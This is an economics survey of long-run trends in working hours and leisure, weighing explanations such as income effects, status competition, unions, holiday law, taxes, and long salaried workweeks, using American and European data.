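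Leisure grew by just under four hours a week in 105 years, though it had been higher in 1980, at about 44 hours. Adults between 25 and 54 had gained almost five hours by 1980 and then lost them all, while people aged 65 and over gained fourteen. Ramey and Francis point out that from 1930 to 2005, output per hour in the United States rose by 460 percent and leisure rose by 3 percent.

The estimates for the early years depend heavily on assumptions. Ramey and Francis tried deliberately extreme assumptions about housework and paid work before 1920, which lowered their estimate of early leisure by three hours a week, and they say that opposite assumptions could raise it by at least two. The century's gain could therefore be as little as two hours or as much as seven. *A Century of Work and Leisure* (Ramey and Francis 2006), an earlier draft, also averaged over the whole population, including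 babies, and found no gain.

The choice most open to challenge is how to count schoolwork. Americans aged 14 to 17 did almost 18 fewer hours of paid work a week in 2005 than in 1900, and almost 18 more hours of schoolwork. Few teenagers would consider that schoolwork leisure, but it is not lost work either.

The two sides agree closely about paid work. The diaries Ramey reanalyzed show that, excluding breaks, men's paid work fell from 48.6 hours a week in 1965 to 39.4 in 2003, while women's rose from 21.0 to 24.8. The census figures, which come from a separate kind of survey, also show men's hours falling and women's rising.

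### The decline since 2019

Working hours have been falling again in recent years, at least in some of the data. In the US household survey, annual hours per person aged 25 and over fell by 36, or 3 percent, between 2019 and 2022. Lee and colleagues attribute just over half of this fall to shorter hours among people with jobs and the rest to a lower employment rate. By contrast, the employment rate accounted for 12.9 of the 14.9 hours lost each year between 2007 and 2013, during the financial crisis and its aftermath.

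Hours fell mostly among people who had worked the most. The tenth of men with the longest hours worked at least 55 hours a week in 2019 and at least 52 in 2022, while the median stayed at 40. Men in the top tenth of earners worked 79 fewer hours a year than that group had in 2019, and men in the two lowest-paid tenths did not cut back.

Lee and colleagues think workers chose to work fewer hours. Employers had unusually many vacancies in 2022, so people who wanted more hours could probably have found them, and the hours people said they wanted in surveys fell sharply. Hours per worker also fell between 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic was receding, which makes illness and closed schools less likely explanations. They conjecture that the pandemic led people to value their free time more, as in "quiet quitting".

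In Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll data, the decline came largely from other workers. The average week shrank from 33.2 hours at the end of 2021 to 32.7 in the third quarter of 2023. Retail, hotels and restaurants accounted for more than half of that drop, though they supply only a fifth of private-sector hours. Both findings can be true, because payroll records don't show when salaried managers go home earlier.

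It is also unclear how much of the decline in the payroll series was new. The average week had lengthened early in the pandemic, probably because shops and restaurants laid off many part-timers, and part of the later fall reversed that increase. The average was 32.9 hours at the end of 2019. Its usual decline of 0.12 percent a year would have brought it to about 32.8 by late 2023, so the actual figure was only a few minutes a week below trend.

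In Europe, the recent fall in hours per worker more clearly continues an earlier decline. Total hours and employment had recovered from the pandemic by 2022, but hours per worker had not. By mid-2023, according to Astinova and colleagues at the IMF, hours per worker were back on their earlier downward path. Using surveys of 24 million workers in 25 countries, they found that the average week fell from 35.4 hours in 2003 to 32.9 in 2019, or nearly 0.5 percent a year. A separate calculation in the same study, based on the change in total hours, gives only about 0.2 percent a year, so the rate of decline is less certain than the decline itself.

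The averages include people who had a job but did not work in the survey week. Workers' reported usual weekly hours fell by about an hour less after 2003 than these averages did. In 2019 a quarter of employed mothers with a child under five had worked no hours in the survey week, compared with 9 percent of all workers, largely because of parental leave. Shifts toward groups and jobs with shorter hours explained at most a fifth of the decline. The rest came from shorter hours within each group, especially among men with young children and people under 30, more of whom combined part-time work with study.

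Astinova and colleagues attribute most of the decline to rising income. Hours fell most in the European countries where people had worked longest and where income grew fastest, and desired hours fell along with actual hours. If everyone could work as much as they wanted in a usual week, total labor input would rise by only about 1.3 percent. But the hours people say they want depend partly on what they are used to. The most common answer is 40 hours, which is also the legal standard week in most of Europe.

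*Who wants to work more?*, by European Central Bank economists Berson and Weißler (2025), emphasizes that the share of employees working no hours in the survey week jumped during the pandemic and came down only slowly, while the share working very long weeks kept shrinking, as it had for a decade. About 10 percent of workers in their sample wanted more hours, according to Euronews (2025). In most euro-area countries, hours per employee were still below their pre-pandemic level when Berson and Weißler wrote.

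AI can't have contributed much to these trends. The US household figures end in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, and the detailed European surveys end in 2019. European hours were falling by 0.2 to 0.5 percent a year before employers had chatbots, so a fall at that rate in the late 2020s would not be evidence of AI displacement.

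## Why might working hours have stopped falling?

American hours per worker fell at close to the usual rate until about 1980 and then stopped falling, while Europeans kept shortening their work year. Economists disagree about whether American workers wanted this. Some suggest that workers may prefer extra money to extra time off, or may mind their jobs less than their grandparents did. Others emphasize the options available to workers, which depend on unions, labor law, the cost of hiring and taxes.

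### Income and substitution effects that cancel

Most models of the whole economy assume that growth leaves hours unchanged. In 1988 the economists Robert King, Charles Plosser and Sergio Rebelo worked out which preferences have that property when wages rise steadily, and macroeconomists have relied on them ever since. In one simple member of this family, known as KPR preferences, a person's satisfaction depends on spending *c* and hours of work *h*:

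*satisfaction = log(c) − d × h*

The constant *d* is the unpleasantness of an hour's work. Suppose the worker spends everything they earn, so that *c* equals the wage *w* times *h*. Because satisfaction from spending is logarithmic, each extra dollar is worth 1/*c*, and an extra hour, which earns *w* dollars, adds *w*/*c*, or 1/*h*. The worker stops when that gain falls to *d*, at *h* = 1/*d*, which doesn't depend on the wage. Doubling the wage doubles what an hour of work can buy (the substitution effect) but halves the value of each extra dollar (the income effect), so the two cancel.

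The best evidence that the income and substitution effects of rising wages exactly cancel is that American hours per adult have been flat since World War II. But economists adopted this assumption largely because of that record, so the match is a weak test. The assumption fits poorly almost everywhere else. If the two effects always cancel, something else must have cut the American work year by a third between 1870 and 1950.

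Boppart and Krusell get their stronger income effect by changing the KPR formula, in which satisfaction depends on *c* × *v*(*h*) and *v* shrinks as hours *h* rise. They replace *v*(*h*) with *v*(*h* × *c*^(ν/(1−ν))), so that an hour of work becomes more burdensome as consumption *c* rises. The parameter ν (nu) sets the strength of this effect, and ν = 0 gives the KPR formula. Boppart and Krusell prove that, under standard assumptions, no other preferences produce a steady fall in hours when productivity grows steadily. If productivity grows each year by a factor γ, hours change by the factor γ^(−ν) and consumption by γ^(1−ν).

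In a 2017 presentation with Jonna Olsson, Boppart and Krusell take 2 percent productivity growth and a 0.4 percent annual fall in hours as typical of a large set of countries. The value of ν follows directly:

*1.02^(−ν) = 0.996, so ν = −log(0.996) ÷ log(1.02) = 0.0040 ÷ 0.0198 ≈ 0.2*

This is the hours elasticity without its minus sign, so it is close in size to the −0.15 that Andreescu and colleagues estimated. Boppart and Krusell report that a 2014 study of household data on individual wages and hours, by Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante, implies a similar ν of 0.184.

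A ν of 0.2 also implies a much longer week than the fifteen hours Keynes predicted. A century of 2 percent growth multiplies productivity by about seven, which at that ν would shorten a 48-hour week to 32 hours. Reaching fifteen hours would take a ν of about 0.6.

On this view the American plateau needs a special explanation. Part of it is that women entered paid work, which held up hours per adult. For the plateau in hours per worker since 1980, Boppart and Krusell's most useful suggestion is that the median American wage has grown little. Workers who get no raise have no new income to spend on time off, and wage growth slowed in the late 1970s, about when hours per worker leveled off.

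Well-paid workers would be expected to have cut their hours the most, because their wages grew quickly. Yet *Varieties of the rat race* (Behringer, Gonzalez Granda and van Treeck, 2022) cites research showing that by the 2000s very long weeks were most common among the best-paid American men, though they had earlier been more common among the low-paid. Extra pay for long hours may be one reason. Boppart and Krusell offer others, such as that people who find work less of a burden may also study harder and so earn more.

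The 2017 presentation tests the model by starting from American households in 2008 and running it backward to 1960 using actual changes in taxes, population and inequality. The model reproduces men's and women's hours surprisingly well, but only with the assumption that an hour of work was about 5.5 times as costly to women in 1960 as in 2008. That adjustment is so large that it mostly reflects what the theory doesn't explain.

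A rival account can produce both the early fall and the later plateau. Suppose people need a fixed minimum *m* of spending before anything else counts, an idea economists call Stone-Geary preferences. Satisfaction is then log(*c* − *m*) − *d* × *h*, and the same steps as before lead to

*h = 1/d + m/w*

If 1/*d* is 30 hours and the minimum is $200 a week, someone earning $20 an hour works 40 hours. At $40 an hour the week shrinks to 35, and at $80 to 32.5, but it never goes below 30. Gilmore found roughly this pattern, with the factory week leveling off once countries are rich. Keynes expected people to work much less once they had met their absolute needs, but in this formula hours stop falling because those needs have been met.

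This explanation fits Europe less well, because hours per worker kept falling there in countries as productive as the United States. Boppart and Krusell also doubt that it can explain a 150-year decline at a roughly constant rate.

### New goods and richer neighbors

The minimum a household feels it needs may rise as new products appear and other people spend more. Whaples summarizes the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt's argument that American businesses in the 1920s came to see shorter hours as a threat to growth, and used advertising to offer workers more things to buy instead of more free time.

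Hunnicutt's best case is Kellogg's, the cereal company, which introduced a six-hour day during the Depression. When the war ended, 87 percent of its women and 71 percent of its men voted to go back to six hours. By 1957 most departments had switched to eight, and the last one followed in 1985. Workers told Hunnicutt that they had needed the money to buy consumer goods and keep up with the neighbors. Some men added that their wives did not like having them around the house. This is one company, and Whaples warns that people tend to reinterpret their past choices to make them seem reasonable.

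Thorstein Veblen, an American economist, argued in 1899 that people copy the spending of those above them. They copy the spending rather than the leisure because strangers can see it. Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, turn this into a model in which people value only what they spend beyond some fraction *v* of what a richer group spends. With the wage written out, hours are

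*h = 1/d + v × (spending of the rich) ÷ w*

This is the fixed-minimum formula, except that the minimum rises with the spending of the rich. If *v* is 5 percent and the rich spend $4,000 a week, a worker on $20 an hour again works 40 hours. If the worker's wage and the spending of the rich both double, the week stays at 40 hours, so growth shared equally leaves hours unchanged. If only the spending of the rich doubles, the week lengthens to 50 hours.

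Bowles and Park tested the idea on annual hours in ten rich countries from 1963 to 1998. They measured inequality as the pay of a worker at the 90th percentile divided by the pay of the median worker, and controlled for unemployment, women's share of jobs and lasting differences between countries. A rise of one standard deviation in inequality was associated with 3.4 percent longer hours, or about 80 minutes in a 40-hour week. Taken literally, this estimate implies that inequality accounted for 59 percent of the difference between American and Swedish hours in 1992. With two other measures of inequality, the increases were smaller, at 2.2 and 1.8 percent.

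Behringer and colleagues later found the same association in 17 European countries and the United States between 1983 and 2019, and the economist Constantinos Alexiou found it in 24 rich countries from 1990 to 2015. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Doing the best you can* charts the whole twentieth century. Over that time, Sweden went from having the most inequality and the longest hours to being one of the most equal countries, with the most free time.

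In 1950, American families of four said in surveys that to get along they needed at least 68 percent of the median income for a family like theirs. Behringer and colleagues report that the figure had fallen to 53 percent by 1980 and has exceeded 70 percent in recent years. It began rising around the time hours per worker stopped falling.

Proving that inequality causes long hours is harder, because long hours at the top also raise inequality. Bowles and Park got nearly the same results when they used the previous year's inequality, but inequality changes so slowly that this is a weak check. A companion study by Park gives more persuasive evidence. In American localities where men's pay was more unequal, the wives of men with full-time jobs were more likely to work, and their jobs probably didn't cause the inequality in men's pay. But unequal places may also be more expensive, which could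 be why more wives worked.

The theory fits the evidence worst in Scandinavia, where inequality is low but hours per adult are fairly long. Its simplest version also predicts that the lowest paid feel the most pressure to work long hours, because the formula divides by the wage, but the highest paid now work the longest weeks. Bowles and Park's fuller version, in which each income group copies the next one up, reduces this problem.

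New goods can also shorten working hours. *Cheap Thrills*, a study of recreation prices across US regions and across countries, finds that cheaper recreation pushes people toward working fewer hours. A television makes an evening off more appealing, so the effect of new products on the workweek depends on whether they take money or time to enjoy.

### Jobs that people mind less

Consumption per person in a large group of rich countries more than tripled between 1960 and 2019. Over the same years, hours per person rose 13 percent in the United States and fell 15 percent on average in the other countries. In *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work*, Epstein and Kimball (2021) suggest that hours may have changed so little because jobs got better.

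In the formulas above, *d*, the unpleasantness of work, was constant. If work instead becomes less unpleasant as wages rise, the fall in *d* can offset the income effect. In Epstein and Kimball's model, firms compete for workers with comfort as well as pay. They can spend money on amenities such as air conditioning, demand less effort, or organize work better, for example by giving people clear instructions and flexible schedules. As an economy grows, firms can afford to offer both higher wages and pleasanter jobs, so hours can hold steady even though the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect.

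Jobs would have to become much more pleasant to keep hours from falling. In the 2017 model, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to consumption raised to the power 1.7. If wages double and hours stay the same, an hour's pay is worth about 62 percent as much to the worker as before (2 to the power of −0.7). The unpleasantness of an hour would therefore have to fall by nearly 40 percent with each doubling of wages to keep people working as long. Epstein and Kimball similarly conclude from their own equations that improvements large enough to keep hours from falling would also matter a great deal for people's welfare, even compared with ordinary productivity growth.

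The evidence is mixed. The enjoyment ratings that Ramey used suggest that many people do not mind their jobs much. *The Changing Disutility of Work* (Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl, 2018) finds that since 1950 people have moved out of the occupations in which workers report the most pain and tiredness. These shifts have made work happier and more meaningful for women, but more stressful and less meaningful for men. This matches the trends in hours per person, which rose for women and fell for men. But the study captures only shifts between occupations, so it misses improvements within the same job, such as air conditioning.

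The comparison with Europe is the main difficulty. Europeans also left farms and mines for offices, and their hours kept falling.

### Unions and the forty-hour norm

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 is the most obvious possible reason the workweek has stayed at 40 hours. According to *Trends in Hours of Work in the United States* (Rones, Gardner and Ilg, 2001), the Act set a standard week of 44 hours, falling to 40 in the third year, and required employers to pay time and a half beyond that. It allows longer weeks but makes the extra hours more expensive. For a worker on $20 an hour, the fortieth hour costs the employer $20 and the forty-first costs $30. This gives employers a reason to stop at 40 hours but no reason to go lower.

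The forty-hour week was partly a result of politics. In 1933 the Senate passed a bill for a thirty-hour week, by 53 votes to 30, as a way to spread jobs. Whaples recounts that President Franklin Roosevelt supported it at first, then withdrew his support under pressure from business. Had the bill become law, thirty hours might have become just as fixed a norm, though at Kellogg's, the closest thing to a test, workers gradually moved up to forty.

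The best evidence for the 40-hour norm is that the median American man reported exactly 40 hours in every year that Lee and colleagues examined. But the norm had eroded long before then without moving the average much. Rones and colleagues found that between 1976 and 1993 the share of nonfarm employees working exactly 40 hours fell from 44.6 to 40.3 percent, while the share working 49 or more rose from 13.0 to 18.5 percent. The average week rose by about an hour over the period, and an aging workforce accounted for much of that. The Fair Labor Standards Act's overtime rules exclude many managers and professionals, and the Act also doesn't explain why hours per adult have been as flat in Canada as in the United States.

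Unions could matter because workers find it hard to get shorter hours on their own. A machinist who wants a 35-hour week usually needs the whole shift to want one, and a union can bargain for everyone at once. If so, hours would stop falling where unions are weak. Huberman and Minns find that hours since 1950 have been shorter where unions are stronger. They also find that hours before 1913 were shorter where a larger share of men could vote, their measure of workers' power.

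Other results are less favorable to the union explanation. Bowles and Park found a large association between unions and short hours across countries, but it disappeared when they compared each country with its own past. This counts against the explanation, which depends on hours responding as unions weaken. Behringer and colleagues, however, link centralized wage bargaining to shorter hours, so the level at which unions negotiate may matter more than how many members they have.

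Unions also seem to have played a modest role in the earlier fall in hours. Whaples compared workweeks around the time of the First World War across 274 American cities and 118 industries. He attributed about half of the fall in hours to rising wages, a fifth to lower immigration and a seventh to union growth. State laws limiting hours made little difference in his comparison of cities, possibly because legislatures passed them after hours had already fallen. After the Second World War, union leaders occasionally announced a new campaign for shorter hours, but most workers did not want one.

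Boppart and Krusell generally think that institutions respond over long periods to what people want. Andreescu and colleagues think roughly the opposite, that hours fell because workers had the power to reduce them. The American evidence favors Boppart and Krusell on the weekly schedule but not on paid vacations.

### The cost of one more employee

Some costs of employing a person do not depend on how long they work. Health insurance is the main American example, since most working-age people there get it through an employer. Suppose insurance costs a firm $12,000 a year per employee and the firm needs 6,000 hours of work. Three people working 2,000 hours each cost $36,000 to insure, and four people working 1,500 hours each cost $48,000. The firm pays $12,000 more for the same labor, so it will resist a shorter working year even if the workers would accept the lower pay.

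The overtime premium, by contrast, encourages employers to hire rather than extend hours. At $25 an hour, an overtime hour costs an extra $12.50. Insurance for a new full-time employee adds $6 to each hour, so hiring is still cheaper. Overtime becomes cheaper once costs per head exceed half of annual pay, or $25,000 for this worker. Employers pay nothing extra when salaried managers without overtime rights work long hours, so any cost per head is a reason to hire fewer of them and have each work longer.

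The reasoning is sound, but direct evidence is scarce. Whaples mentions that the growth of such costs at Kellogg's led management to push workers toward the longer day, so workers' wish for more money was not the only reason for the change. The timing also roughly fits, since employers a century ago did not have to consider health insurance.

Canada again doesn't fit the explanation that employer health insurance kept hours from falling. Birinci, Karabarbounis and See (2026) point out in *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?* that core public health coverage in the other countries they study, including Canada, does not depend on having a job. Canadian hours per adult were flat anyway. Employers also have an incentive to keep hours short in part-time jobs that come without insurance, and the spread of part-time work in shops and restaurants was the largest contributor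 to the decline in average weekly hours per job in the United States.

### Taxes, or unions and holidays?

In 2004 the economist Edward Prescott argued that taxes explain practically all of the difference in hours between Americans and Europeans. The two had worked about the same amount in the early 1970s, and by the mid-1990s Americans worked 50 percent more than Germans, French people and Italians. Prescott's measure combines taxes on earnings with taxes on spending:

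*share of pay a worker can spend = (1 − tax on earnings) ÷ (1 + tax on spending)*

With a 40 percent tax on earnings and a 20 percent sales tax, a worker who earns $100 can buy $50 worth of goods. With rates of 25 and 8 percent, the same $100 buys $69 worth.

High taxes in Europe encourage people to work less through the substitution effect, because a worker who takes time off gives up only $50 of goods for every $100 of pay. Taxes might also lead people to work more by making them poorer, but European governments return much of the money in services and benefits, so the average household is not much poorer. Prescott concluded that Europeans would work as much as Americans if they had American taxes.

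Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote replied in 2005 that unions and labor regulation explain most of the gap. They argued that people respond to taxes strongly enough to explain the difference among women but not among men, and suggested that some of the apparent effect of taxes comes from the benefits that taxes fund. Part of their case is that European law guarantees paid vacations, while the United States has no legal minimum. In the Huberman and Minns figures, days off account for nearly half of the gap between German and American work years.

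Historical evidence counts against both the tax and the union explanations. Huberman and Minns find that around 1900, when taxes were low and unions weak, Americans already tended to work longer than Europeans, after allowing for income. Europeans also had more than twice as many days off. Huberman and Minns attribute the difference to geography, arguing that workers in thinly settled countries lived closer to their jobs, so going in for an extra day was easier. Behringer and colleagues cite further evidence against the tax theory. Hours fell fastest before the Second World War, when few people paid income tax, and Scandinavians combine high taxes with long hours per adult.

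Birinci and colleagues bring the comparison up to date, using hours per adult in 20 countries.

| Hours per adult (United States = 100) | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 95 | 72 | 77 |
| Germany | 127 | 76 | 83 |
| Italy | 84 | 72 | 79 |
| Sweden | 100 | 89 | 99 |
| United Kingdom | 102 | 91 | 99 |
| Average of 20 countries | 99 | 85 | 92 |

The German figure for the 1970s looks too high, since employed Germans already worked fewer hours per year than employed Americans in 1973. Without Germany, the average for that decade would be about 97, which does not change the overall pattern.

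Lower employment and shorter hours per worker contributed about equally to the gap that opened between Europe and the United States after the 1970s. About half of that gap has since closed, entirely because of employment. Employment rose by 11 percent relative to the United States between the 1990s and the 2010s, while hours per worker fell by another 2 percent. This suggests that the two sides of the debate were partly explaining different things, since holiday law directly affects hours per worker, while taxes and benefits mainly affect whether people work at all. Birinci and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent rise in pay would increase employment by about 3 percent and the typical worker's hours by only 0.6 percent.

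They find that changes in tax rates since 2000 had little effect on working hours outside Sweden. They argue that American hours per adult have fallen since then mainly because of government benefits for people without jobs, above all Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Medicaid enrollment grew from about 20 million in the early 1970s to almost 100 million in the early 2020s. People who can get health insurance without a job have less reason to take a low-paid one.

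That conclusion depends on their model, which takes wages as given and uses the pay of similar workers to estimate what people without jobs could earn. Someone whose job has disappeared, but whose former colleagues are still well paid, could look in the model like someone who prefers benefits, so such models could miss displacement.

Taxes cannot explain the plateau in American working hours. Boppart and Krusell note that the tax cuts of the 1980s came at about the time American hours per adult stopped falling and began to rise. But if the income effect outweighs the substitution effect, taxes would have had to keep falling to hold hours steady. Richard Rogerson's estimates, which Boppart and Krusell reproduce, show that the average tax rate on American labor rose by about eight percentage points over the postwar decades as a whole.

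### Ranking the explanations

An income effect slightly stronger than the substitution effect is the best-supported explanation. A ν of about 0.2 roughly fits more than a century of working hours in many countries, and household data give nearly the same value. Together with women's entry into paid work and stagnant median pay, this income effect accounts for much of the American plateau, but the long hours of well-paid workers remain a serious problem for the explanation.

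Holiday law is the next explanation for the gap in working hours between Europe and the United States, and the days off can be counted directly. The case that unions themselves explain the gap is weaker.

Status competition ranks third. It may help explain what the income effect can't, and inequality is associated with long hours in several sets of countries and periods, but nobody has shown convincingly which causes which. Taxes and benefits come next because they explain who has a job better than how long people work. More pleasant jobs and per-employee costs are plausible explanations but poorly measured. The forty-hour norm explains why so many people report the same hours better than why the average stopped falling. Exact cancellation of the income and substitution effects ranks last because it describes little beyond North America after 1950.

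Most of these explanations treat the plateau as a choice, in which workers prefer more money to more free time for reasons of taste, pay or comfort. Taxes change that trade-off. Status competition also involves a choice, but one people might be glad to escape, because nobody would fall behind if everyone cut their hours at once. Explanations based on the forty-hour norm, weak unions and costs per employee treat the plateau as a constraint on workers who would accept less pay for more free time but are not able to make that trade.

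Surveys suggest that hours stopped falling because workers preferred it that way. Bowles and Park cite several in which a majority of employees preferred their current hours and pay to more or less of both. Most workers in the European Community said they would rather have a raise than a shorter week at the same pay. But people get used to the hours they have, so answers given after decades of forty-hour weeks may partly reflect limits on their choice of hours. Kellogg's workers voted for a six-hour day in 1946, when many of them had recently worked one, but eleven years later only about a quarter of the workforce still worked six hours.

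## Who now works long hours, and who works few?

The best-paid Americans don't work the shortest weeks, although they should if people take more time off as they get richer. Average hours hide this because they combine a lawyer's 55-hour week with a shop assistant's 20. Americans at work averaged 38.3 hours a week in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual table *Persons at work in agriculture and nonagricultural industries by hours of work* (2025). Nearly half worked exactly 40 hours, 23 percent worked less than 35, and 14 percent worked 49 or more.

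### The low-paid used to work longest

In the 1890s the lowest-paid Americans worked the longest days. In *The Wage and the Length of the Work Day* (1998), Costa ranked prime-aged men and women by wage and compared how long each tenth worked. The figures below come from *Shorter Hours Raise Living Standard of the Poor* (1998), a summary of Costa's research by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

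| Hours worked per day | 1890s | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid tenth | nearly 11 | about 7.5 |
| Best-paid tenth | almost 9 | about 8.5 |

The workday of the lowest-paid workers shrank by about three and a half hours, while that of the best paid shrank by only about half an hour. By 1973 the gap between the two groups was small, and by 1991 the best paid worked the longest days. Costa found the same reversal within industries and occupations, so the replacement of mill hands by office managers cannot fully explain it.

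Daily figures understate how much the working hours of the best paid fell, because most people in the 1890s worked six days a week. Assuming a six-day week then and a five-day week in 1991, weekly hours fell from about 54 to 42.5 for the best-paid tenth and from about 66 to 37.5 for the lowest-paid tenth.

The reversal also changed how hours affect inequality. Suppose one worker earns three times as much per hour as another. At 1890s hours (9 a day for the better-paid worker and 11 for the other), the better-paid worker earned about 2.5 times as much a day. At 1991 hours (8.5 and 7.5), the ratio was 3.4. Costa estimates that between 1973 and 1991 differences in hours accounted for 26 percent of the earnings inequality between the top and bottom tenths of men.

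Costa attributes this to a change in how people respond to pay. Between 1890 and 1919, real wages rose 43 percent and the working day fell from 10 hours to 8. If higher wages caused the whole decline, the elasticity of hours with respect to wages was about −0.6, four times the −0.15 that Andreescu and colleagues estimated over two centuries. But other things also changed in those years, including the wartime labor shortage, so the true response was probably smaller. Still, by 1991 higher wages no longer led people to work shorter days.

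### Why salaried men stayed late

Much of the change came from very long workweeks. In *The Expanding Workweek?*, Kuhn and Lozano (2005) used the CPS to count men aged 25 to 64, excluding the self-employed, who usually worked 50 or more hours a week on their main job.

| Percent usually working 50 hours or more | 1980 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| All employed men | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| Full-time men on hourly pay | 7.3 | 9.4 |
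| Full-time men on salaries | 22.7 | 32.2 |
| Full-time men with college degrees | 22.2 | 30.5 |

Long weeks did not become more common among high school dropouts. In 1983 the worst-paid fifth of men were still more likely than the best-paid fifth to work long weeks, but by 2002 the best paid were twice as likely as the worst paid to do so. Nearly all of the overall rise came in the 1980s. In the 1990s long weeks kept spreading among the best paid but became rarer among the less skilled, and the average stayed flat.

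Kuhn and Lozano found that men's movement into occupations with long hours explains little of the rise in long workweeks. If the share of men working long weeks within each of 315 occupations had stayed at its 1983–85 level and only the mix of occupations had changed, the overall share would have risen from 16.3 to 17.0 percent. It actually rose to 20.4 percent. *Trends in hours of work since the mid-1970s*, by Rones, Ilg and Gardner, reports a similar result for men and women together. The number of employees working 49 hours or more grew by 5.1 million between 1985 and 1993, and shifts toward long-hours occupations explain only 8 percent of that growth.

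Higher wages don't explain the rise in long weeks either. During the 1980s, the share of the middle fifth of male earners who worked long weeks rose from 12.1 to 18.0 percent, while their real hourly pay fell 6.4 percent.

The remaining possible explanation was the reward for extra hours. A salaried employee who stays until eight earns nothing more that week, but may later get a bonus, a raise or a promotion. If so, people who habitually work long weeks should have higher salaries than colleagues who work 40 hours. In 1983–85, a salaried man working 55 hours earned 10.5 percent more than a comparable man working 40 in the same occupation. By 2000–02, the difference was 24.5 percent. For someone earning $1,000 for a 40-hour week, the 15 extra hours paid $105, or $7 an hour, in the first period and $245, or about $16 an hour, in the second. Pay for a 40-hour week had hardly changed in real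 terms, so there was little income effect to make people work less.

Kuhn and Lozano's test only partly supports this explanation. They grouped salaried men in five ways, by broad and detailed industry, by broad and detailed occupation, and by age and education. If the premium for long hours were the cause, long weeks should have spread most in the groups where the premium grew most. They did not, and in some versions the relationship was negative. The gap between high and low earners who were in the same group and worked the same hours did predict the spread of long weeks. That relationship was positive in all 20 versions of the test and statistically significant in 18. It disappeared when Kuhn and Lozano repeated the exercise with groups of randomly chosen men.

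Kuhn and Lozano interpret this as a tournament, in which people compete for the better-paid positions above them and work harder when the prizes get larger. In line with this, the share of employees at large and medium-sized firms who could get bonuses not tied to output rose from 17 percent in 1983 to 42 percent in 1997. But a firm that starts demanding more from its managers may also widen the pay gaps among them, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Kuhn and Lozano do not try to explain why firms changed their pay. They also note that time-diary studies by John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey show no rise in long hours, perhaps because the busiest men are the least likely to fill in a diary. That guess is reasonable, but nobody can check it from the diaries themselves.

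### Jobs that punish shorter hours

Kuhn and Lozano found that working 55 hours instead of 40 brought only 24.5 percent more pay for 37.5 percent more work. The economist Claudia Goldin has drawn attention to jobs where pay rises more than proportionally with hours, especially in law, finance and some parts of business. A client in the middle of a merger wants the lawyer who knows the case, because a colleague who takes over has to learn it first. Employers will therefore pay much more per hour for someone who is always available than for someone who isn't.

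Goldin often contrasts pharmacy with jobs in which longer hours raise hourly pay. Pharmacists share records and sell standard products, so one can pick up where another left off, and half the hours bring roughly half the pay.

Paying more per hour for longer weeks encourages couples to divide paid work unequally. Suppose a law firm pays $4,000 for a 60-hour week and $1,500 for a 30-hour week. Two married lawyers who each work 30 hours earn $3,000 between them, but if one works 60 hours and the other stays home, they earn $4,000. Two married pharmacists paid $50 an hour earn $3,000 however they divide the 60 hours. Goldin's main interest is the pay gap between men and women, because in couples with children the woman usually takes the shorter job. But the same pay structure makes it expensive to spread work over more people, whatever the reason for doing so.

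### The long week retreats

Accounts of overworked professionals often rely on data from the 1980s and 1990s, but the trend has since reversed. The table covers people working outside farming and combines the distribution in Rones and colleagues with the BLS figures for 2024.

| Percent of people at work | 1976 | 1993 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 34 hours | 24.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| 35 to 39 hours | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
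| Exactly 40 hours | 44.6 | 40.3 | 48.9 |
| 41 to 48 hours | 10.6 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| 49 hours or more | 13.0 | 18.5 | 13.7 |

Very long weeks are about as common as they were in 1976, and more people work exactly 40 hours than in either earlier year. BLS redesigned the survey in 1994, which could account for part of the difference. The 2024 figures also include the self-employed, a third of whom worked 49 hours or more in 1993, so the share of employees working that long is probably lower than 13.7 percent.

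Men in their prime working years account for much of the decline in hours. Male employees aged 25 to 54 averaged 44.1 hours a week in 1995. In 2024 men of that age averaged 41.6, according to BLS's *Persons at work in nonagricultural industries*, while women's average had risen slightly, from 37.4 to 37.8. The gap between men and women shrank from almost seven hours to under four.

The hours of the longest-working men began to fall well before the pandemic. According to Lee and colleagues, the threshold for the top tenth fell from 57 hours a week in 2007 to 55 in 2013, then to 52 after 2019. The threshold for the top quarter fell from 48 hours to 45 between 2007 and 2013 and has stayed there. The Great Recession may have started the decline, but the thresholds didn't rise again when the economy recovered.

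More recently, younger workers have cut their hours most. A Gallup survey found that between 2019 and 2024 full-time workers under 35 shortened their week by nearly two hours and older ones by just under one (BenefitsPRO, *US full time workers putting in fewer hours Gallup finds*, 2025). Family life may be part of the reason. *Is It Daddy Time Yet?* (Li, 2025) uses CPS data on American fathers from 1989 to 2020 and finds that more recent cohorts worked fewer hours around the birth of a child. The change was modest but larger among college graduates, who had driven the rise in long weeks.

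Employed graduates still work longer hours than other workers, but not by much. In a 2026 table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the average week was 39.8 hours for workers with at least a bachelor's degree and 37.7 for those who hadn't finished high school. Less educated people have fallen further behind graduates in employment than in hours per worker.

### More free time, and less of it chosen

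Aguiar and Hurst found that less-educated Americans gained more leisure than graduates, even as graduates pulled ahead in wages. The NBER summary of Costa's work interprets a similar pattern optimistically, concluding that the poor no longer have less time for fun.

The extra leisure of less-educated men is good news only if they chose it. Kuhn and Lozano found that from 1980 to 2001 employment fell most among the least-educated men and only slightly among graduates. Some of the measured leisure gain among the least educated therefore comes from lost jobs, so not all of it should be counted as an improvement in living standards.

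### Men without jobs

*What's really going on with men and work?*, a 2026 brief from the American Institute for Boys and Men, separates several declines that headlines tend to merge. The broadest is mostly due to an aging population. The participation rate, the share of men aged 16 and over who were working or looking for work, fell from 75 percent in 2000 to 68 percent in 2025. It would have fallen only to 73 percent if the age mix had stayed as it was in 2000.

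Among men aged 25 to 54, most of whom have finished school and not yet retired, participation fell from 92 to 89 percent. Since 1976, their participation has dropped more at lower levels of education, by about 3 percentage points among those with bachelor's degrees, 6 among those with some college and 8 among those with a high school education or less.

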